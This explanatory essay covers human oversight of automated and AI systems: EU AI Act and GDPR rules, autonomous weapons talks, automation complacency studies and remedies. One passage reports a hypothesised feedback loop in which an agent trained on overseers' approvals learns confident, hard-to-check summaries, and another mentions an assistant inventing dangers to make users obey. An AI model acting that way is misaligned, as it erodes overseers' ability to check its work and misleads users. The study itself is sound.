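The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or marks exams. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. For example, a provider might sell a program that ranks job applicants, and a recruiter at the firm that buys it would oversee the results.

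The provider must design the program so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A program that sorts 20 applications for a recruiter who reads them all needs less oversight than one that rejects 5,000 people before anyone reads their applications.

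Article 14 then lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The recruiter must be able to understand what the program can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong. For example, if it learned from the records of firms that hired few women, she needs to know that it may undervalue female applicants.

The recruiter must be able to stay aware of **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on the program's rankings. Laws rarely name a psychological bias like this, but the duty is weak because someone can know about automation bias and still have it, and Article 14 doesn't expressly require the provider to test how often recruiters catch the program's mistakes.

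The recruiter needs to **interpret the output correctly**. A score of 82 might be the applicant's estimated chance of doing the job well, or it might mean the applicant ranks above 82 per cent of the others. The recruiter can't judge whether the score is wrong if she doesn't know which it means.

She must be able to decide not to use the program in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its result. Doing this well takes time, since reading 5,000 rejected applications for 30 seconds each would take her about 42 hours. She therefore also relies on Article 26, which requires her employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

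**Intervene or stop.** She must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. This is simple for a ranking program but harder for software that runs the pumps at a waterworks, where a sudden stop could cause a flood.

Article 14 adds a further check for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum when it would be disproportionate.

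Article 14 covers two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, causal power and epistemic access, fairly well. It covers self-control mainly through the duty on automation bias, and it hardly covers fitting intentions. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly has a reason not to look for mistakes, however good the program's interface is. Sterz and colleagues argue that their account is more general and more useful in practice than the Act's.

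None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for most of the uses the Act lists, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products already subject to EU safety law, such as lifts. Systems already on the market when the rules start are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

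Even then, Article 14 won't directly govern emergency braking or aircraft autopilots. The Act leaves cars and civil aircraft to their own safety regulations, though the EU must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes new rules under those regulations.

### The right to a human decision

Article 14 gives power to the recruiter, who works for the firm, but not to the applicant. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, protects the applicant directly by giving people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

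Organisations can still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or on consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. An applicant whom the program rejects automatically might therefore be able to demand that a person look at the application.

A firm can't avoid Article 22 just by adding someone who approves every result. European data protection authorities advise that the reviewer must have the power and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the agency could have said that the lender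 made the decision, even when the lender did little more than follow the score.

The two articles would work best together, because an applicant's right to human intervention does little for them if the recruiter who responds doesn't understand the program. But neither article offers much protection against a recruiter who has read everything and has the authority to disagree with the program, but always agrees with it out of habit.

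### The moral crumple zone

A person who is supposed to oversee a machine can also end up taking the blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

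One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators made serious mistakes, partly because the control room gave them false information.

The Uber crash in Tempe is a less clear case. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They later charged the test operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She could have watched the road and didn't, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber gave her a job people are known to do badly and had disabled the car's own emergency braking. It seems wrong that only she faced criminal charges.

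Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned about this kind of outcome. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so blaming people who lack real control may be unfair and may fail in court. People may sense when they lack such control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less causally connected to a drone crash.

Article 14 could create new crumple zones if firms use it carelessly. An employer could name the recruiter as the responsible overseer, give her 30 seconds per application, and blame her when the program discriminates. The Act makes this harder by placing duties on both the provider and the employer, but courts would still have to find out whether she had any real chance to notice the discrimination.

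Human-first design reduces the problem because a driver who is actually driving can fairly be held responsible for what the car does, except during the second or two when the car takes over. If the car brakes for a shadow and someone is hurt, a police report may record only that the driver stopped suddenly. Carmakers can protect drivers by recording when the system intervened and what its sensors detected, and by letting drivers obtain the data.

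### Weapons rules in 2026

American policy uses a different phrase from "meaningful human control". The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. For example, a ship's defences may have only seconds to hit an incoming missile, so waiting for someone to approve each shot could be fatal.

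The directive therefore allows a person to exercise judgment well before the weapon fires. It also includes something close to a tracking condition, under which a weapon should complete its attack within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it should stop or get further input from an operator. But a weapon can stay within those limits and still fail to detect that a tank crew has surrendered.

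Countries have tried to agree on international rules on autonomous weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to prepare the elements of a possible agreement. The group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair had earlier asked whether people could exercise this indirectly, before the weapon selects a target.

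The draft also contained practical measures, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged countries to keep two of them: assurances that only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission parameters, and an ability to deactivate the weapon. Another paragraph required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regarded this paragraph as part of putting the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

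The experts agreed on a final text in the early hours of 5 September 2026, only after late changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States had insisted on weakening the text, and that it no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing the references to traceability and explainability matters for the tracing condition, which requires a responsible person who understands what the weapon does.

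Some of this survived in different wording. In an unofficial transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said that the text still required control and human judgment. It also contained measures on responsibility and required that people be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances.

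Governments disagree about what this requires. Russia told the same meeting that human control was important but that each state should decide its form. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the words set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. It understood the text to let a weapon act by itself within limits a person had already authorised. The United States had wanted flexibility over how people exercise judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The agreed text is non-binding, so each government can follow its own interpretation for now.

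The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty, although 70 member states favoured negotiations, according to a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, cited by Human Rights Watch. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block one. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The experts can recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A treaty remains possible, but it could again fail for lack of consensus.

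### When may a machine step in?

These laws and talks are mostly about people's power over machines. None of them sets a general rule for when a machine may intervene in what a person is doing. If Article 14 applied to emergency braking, it would require that someone be able to oversee the system and override it where appropriate, but it wouldn't settle whether the car should brake at a 1 per cent chance of a collision or only at 10 per cent. Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents is more specific about which actions need approval, but it too concerns people intervening in a machine's work.

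Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could apply to an assistant that invents a danger to make its user obey, but it doesn't cover when an honest assistant may refuse a request or when a car may overrule its driver.

Rules for particular products, such as the braking tests for new cars and the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, are more precise. Engineers can measure speed and distance, so regulators can write limits for them. For chatbots, companies still make most of these decisions through their own policies.

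A single legal threshold for intervention by every machine would make little sense, because the stakes differ so much. Lawmakers could instead require companies to explain how they chose the threshold, who bears the risk if it is too high or too low, and how often the system intervenes needlessly or fails to intervene when it should. Outsiders could then at least challenge the choice.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a machine may ever overrule a competent adult for that person's own good. The tracking condition can't settle this alone, because an autopilot that turns the alert sailor's boat away from the storm fails to track her reasons but may track those of a manufacturer that wants no deaths on its record. Article 14 doesn't settle it either, since its aim of minimising risks to health and safety would favour turning back, while its duty to allow an override would let her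 sail on.

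## Whether people can use the control they keep

The law can give a recruiter the power to overrule a machine's ranking of applicants, but she can use it only if she notices that the ranking is wrong and can still judge applicants herself. Anyone who supervises a machine needs the same attention and skill, and both tend to fade as the machine does more of the work.

### Ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers who thought operators were unreliable had automated everything they could and left people to do the rest, including taking over when the automation failed.

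Operators lose manual skill when they don't use it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments. After a long period of only watching, the same operator may overshoot, overcorrect, and be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from his own handling. He usually has to take over because something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than normal despite being out of practice.

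Knowledge fades too, because people learn how a plant behaves mostly by running it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators wouldn't have that experience. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes early to find out, but a person who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

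Fitts and colleagues had already warned that watching machines is boring. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

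### Standing by or doing the work

A system that intervenes only in emergencies should cause fewer of these problems. Suppose a woman drives 10,000 miles a year. With automatic emergency braking, she still steers and brakes on all of them. If partial automation handles 9,000 of those miles, she practises on only 1,000 and has to supervise the rest. Neither system gives her much practice at emergencies, but with emergency braking she knows what the traffic around her is doing because she has been driving through it.

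Some evidence from cars supports this. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that people in a driving simulator reacted to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when the car was driving than when they drove themselves. In a field trial that the IIHS describes in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, people using adaptive cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver, were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when driving manually. People using a Volvo system that also steered were more likely to do so. The difference is unsurprising, since a driver who has to steer can't let go for long, but it shows how a remaining task can keep someone involved.

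Neither study tested a system that waits for an emergency, and adaptive cruise control does part of the driving. The case for standby systems therefore rests partly on Bainbridge's reasoning about practice.

Even a system that leaves the person in charge can hide trouble if it acts gradually. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic controls can correct for a growing fault so well that nobody notices it until it is beyond control. A safety filter that blends its corrections into the driver's steering, as the racing drivers preferred, could similarly hide how close a car is to sliding. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. The racing study included a display of how much the filter was changing the steering, which might help drivers notice the danger.

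### The Volvo experiment

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested how well people supervise a car that rarely makes mistakes. They recruited 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automated driving, for three experiments on a closed track in Sweden. Each person sat at the wheel for about 30 minutes while the car drove itself behind another vehicle at up to 70 kilometres per hour. The vehicle in front then swerved, revealing a full rubbish bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead.

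In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only a short instruction to supervise, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The car did not brake in the other two experiments, and these 76 drivers knew much more about its limits. Sixteen had read a two-page manual that made them responsible for safety. The other 60 had half an hour of training, in which they were taught that the car couldn't detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. All 76 got reminders if they looked away too much. Even so, 21 (28 per cent) hit the obstacle.

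Holding the wheel didn't prevent crashes. Half of the trained drivers had to keep their hands on it, and nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who were free to let go. Looking at the road wasn't enough either. The five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment all had their eyes on the road for the last five seconds. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reports that 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, even though they had learned beforehand that it might not. The car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, which seems to have persuaded them more than the instructions did.

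The drivers who crashed also reported more trust in the car, averaging 6.2 on a seven-point scale against 3.8 for the others. But drivers were asked afterwards how much they had trusted the car to handle that particular obstacle. Those who grabbed the wheel had not trusted the car to handle it, so the ratings may partly reflect whether drivers decided to take over, rather than explain why.

People may behave differently on a public road. These drivers knew they were in an experiment, a safety driver sat behind them, and some said afterwards that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Volvo's own staff may also trust a Volvo more than most people would. With only 76 drivers, the true collision rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39 per cent. Most drivers avoided the object, but a driver who fails as a backup even one time in five is a poor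 basis for a safety case.

A clear request to take over may work better than general advice to stay alert. In another Swedish test-track experiment, the car signalled 17 drivers to take control before they reached roadworks, and all of them took over well in advance. The request made it clear that the driver was supposed to act. But these drivers also passed the same roadworks four times, so they were less likely to be surprised than the drivers who encountered the rubbish bag.

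### Checking an AI's answers

People who oversee AI decisions often have more than three seconds, but giving them the last word still doesn't reliably improve the result. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by roughly a quarter of the typical spread in the results (an effect size of −0.23).

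In the experiments, people and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who know less than the AI can't tell which of its answers to reject, so they overrule some of the correct ones. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, before today's models, and measured average performance. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if she catches a rare, fatal mistake.

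More recent work suggests that she often won't catch it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint, ran three experiments with 1,372 people on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

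The first experiment had 359 participants. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its advice 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong.

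In a second experiment, with 485 participants, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The "no AI" figures for this experiment come from a single puzzle that everyone had to solve unaided.

| Puzzles answered correctly | No AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Second, frequent AI users, no time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| Second, frequent AI users, 30 seconds | 33% | 71% | 12% |

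Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's judgement as their own instead of using it as an input. In the first experiment, the gap in people's accuracy between puzzles the AI got right and those it got wrong had a large effect size of 0.81. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

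Relying on the chatbot may have been reasonable. The first experiment's figures suggest that people with access to an AI that is right a fraction *a* of the time should answer about 31.5 + 39.5*a* per cent of the puzzles correctly. This exceeds the 45.8 per cent they managed alone once the AI is right more than 36 per cent of the time. Consulting even a mediocre AI may therefore help someone who only wants a good score, but an overseer who follows four out of five wrong answers is failing at the job of catching the AI's mistakes.

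The experiment probably exaggerates how hard those mistakes are to catch, because the chatbot's wrong answer was also most people's first guess and nobody's health or savings depended on the result. However, the problem did not disappear in a third experiment, with 450 people, where Shaw and Nave paid some of them for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. People could also decline to answer when unsure, but according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice makes them less willing to do so, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

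### Losing the skill to oversee

These experiments lasted less than an hour, so they reveal little about how people's skills change over months of use. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that could become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

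The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If the AI caused the fall, that raises a problem for human-first design, because the doctors had kept control of the instrument and every decision. The AI only pointed things out, but it did so constantly, and the doctors may have searched less hard themselves.

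Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents will do the same to the people who supervise them, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer who lets an agent write the code gets less of the practice that taught her to spot bad code. The agent also produces more plans, tool calls and explanations than she can read, so she takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

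They also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose a tired bookkeeper approves short, confident summaries and questions longer ones that list doubts. If the developer trains the next version on her approvals, the agent learns to write short, confident summaries, which are even harder to check. This could happen without anyone intending it, because it is easier to measure whether she approved a summary than how carefully she checked it.

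The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' accounts of their own boredom and on a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding doesn't show a lasting loss of ability, because someone who does less of the writing might well show less brain activity related to writing. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility, and nobody has yet shown it operating in a commercial product.

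They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks someone to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference makes adapting harder but not impossible. Anthropic's more experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, which might mean they were learning when to pay attention.

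### When oversight becomes an excuse

A rule that requires human oversight could do harm if people oversee machines badly, because it could make a bad system look safe. Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies. Suppose a city wants to use software that predicts which parents will neglect their children. Critics object that its scores are often wrong, and the city replies that a social worker makes every final decision. This answers the critics only if social workers can tell which scores are wrong, and Green found that the evidence mostly suggests people can't do what these policies require. The city can still use software it might otherwise have had to abandon, and the social worker takes the blame for the software's mistakes.

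Green proposes that an agency first show that the software is suitable for the decision and that the planned form of oversight works. The agency would then submit both claims to public review. This shifts the burden away from the social worker, who can't redesign the software or refuse to use it.

The main difficulty is deciding what to compare the software with. Social workers also make mistakes without it, so a demanding standard of proof could keep out a system that would have protected more children than they do alone. Green's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that a human reviewer makes a system safe than as a reason to reject the system. A car's override can give the same false comfort. If drivers can't use it in time, it may mainly let the manufacturer say that the driver was in control. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* argues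 more generally that an illusion of control can be more dangerous than no control at all.

### Remedies for weak oversight

Bainbridge first suggested that operators practice by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, by training on a simulator. Airlines similarly encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time. Unused skills fade, but an employer can't work out from this alone how much practice is enough. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems as well as particular responses.

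She expected classroom teaching without practical exercises to achieve little, because people forget knowledge they have never used. The Volvo results are consistent with this. Sixteen of the 60 trained drivers crashed, compared with five of the 16 who had only read a manual, a difference too small to show that the training helped.

Another remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. A recruiter might have to judge whether an applicant is suitable before the software reveals its score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two related designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who used an AI's advice to make meals healthier. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation, though they still relied on it sometimes. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped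 most, so a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason to leave those designs out. Making a judgement first also takes time, so the method may suit hiring or diagnosis but not preventing an imminent car crash.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend asking people to make fewer, better-chosen decisions. Software can check anything that needs no judgement, and an agent can present a finished piece of work for review instead of asking about each step. The best support for this is indirect, because it comes from two studies that didn't randomly assign people to see fewer requests. Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command less often after they had seen many prompts, and nurses with more alerts reported being less vigilant. Reducing the number of decisions too far could bring back Bainbridge's problem, because someone who makes one real decision a month will be out of practice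 when it arrives. That person would need a clear alert, enough time and some regular work on the same task.

Employers can also test overseers by planting known mistakes in the machine's output. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that anyone who misses them could take a break, switch tasks or retrain. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. This is less of a concern when people already trust an AI too much, but someone who knows that one alarm in ten is a test may react more slowly to a real one. Planted mistakes are also a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could use the results to judge staff performance instead of improving oversight.

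### Do safety systems make people take more risks?

Leaving people in control could also backfire if they take more risks because a safety system protects them. Economists and psychologists call this risk compensation. For example, a driver who knows exactly what the brakes can do may follow the car in front more closely. This differs from the complacency of the Volvo drivers, who mostly believed that the car would handle the obstacle.

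The best-known evidence comes from the 1980s, when Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared Munich taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking during hard braking. The taxis with anti-lock brakes did not have fewer accidents, and observers found that their drivers took corners more sharply and kept to their lane less carefully. Taxi drivers are paid to save time and brake often enough to learn what their brakes can do, so they probably compensate for better brakes more than most people do.

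Drivers have much less chance to learn the limits of emergency braking, which may not act for years. Suppose it would prevent half of all crashes into the vehicle ahead if people drove exactly as before. To cancel that benefit, they would have to get into twice as many dangerous situations. More generally, a system that prevents a fraction e of crashes becomes useless if dangerous situations increase by

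e/(1 − e).

For a system that prevents 9 per cent of crashes, an increase of about 10 per cent would be enough.

Real-world crash figures already include any change in how people drive. Cars with emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without it, so their drivers clearly haven't cancelled out its main benefit. This is less certain for pedestrians and cyclists, where the reduction is only 9 per cent. The sensors may detect people poorly, or some drivers may have become less careful and offset part of the system's benefit.

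Partial automation more clearly changes what drivers do. CleanTechnica's *IIHS Study Highlights Risk Of Using Driver Assistance Technology* (2024) reports that drivers were more likely to do other things while using it, and that some did so while following the system's rules. In the IIHS field trial, drivers using the Volvo system that steered were more likely to look at or handle something else later in the four weeks than at the start. They had become used to the system, so a short test drive would have missed the change.

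Studying only the kind of crash a system prevents can miss some of its side effects. A driver who trusts emergency braking enough to read a message may drift off the road, which the braking can't prevent. Researchers could check whether cars with emergency braking leave the road more often than the same models without it, after adjusting for who buys them and how far they are driven.
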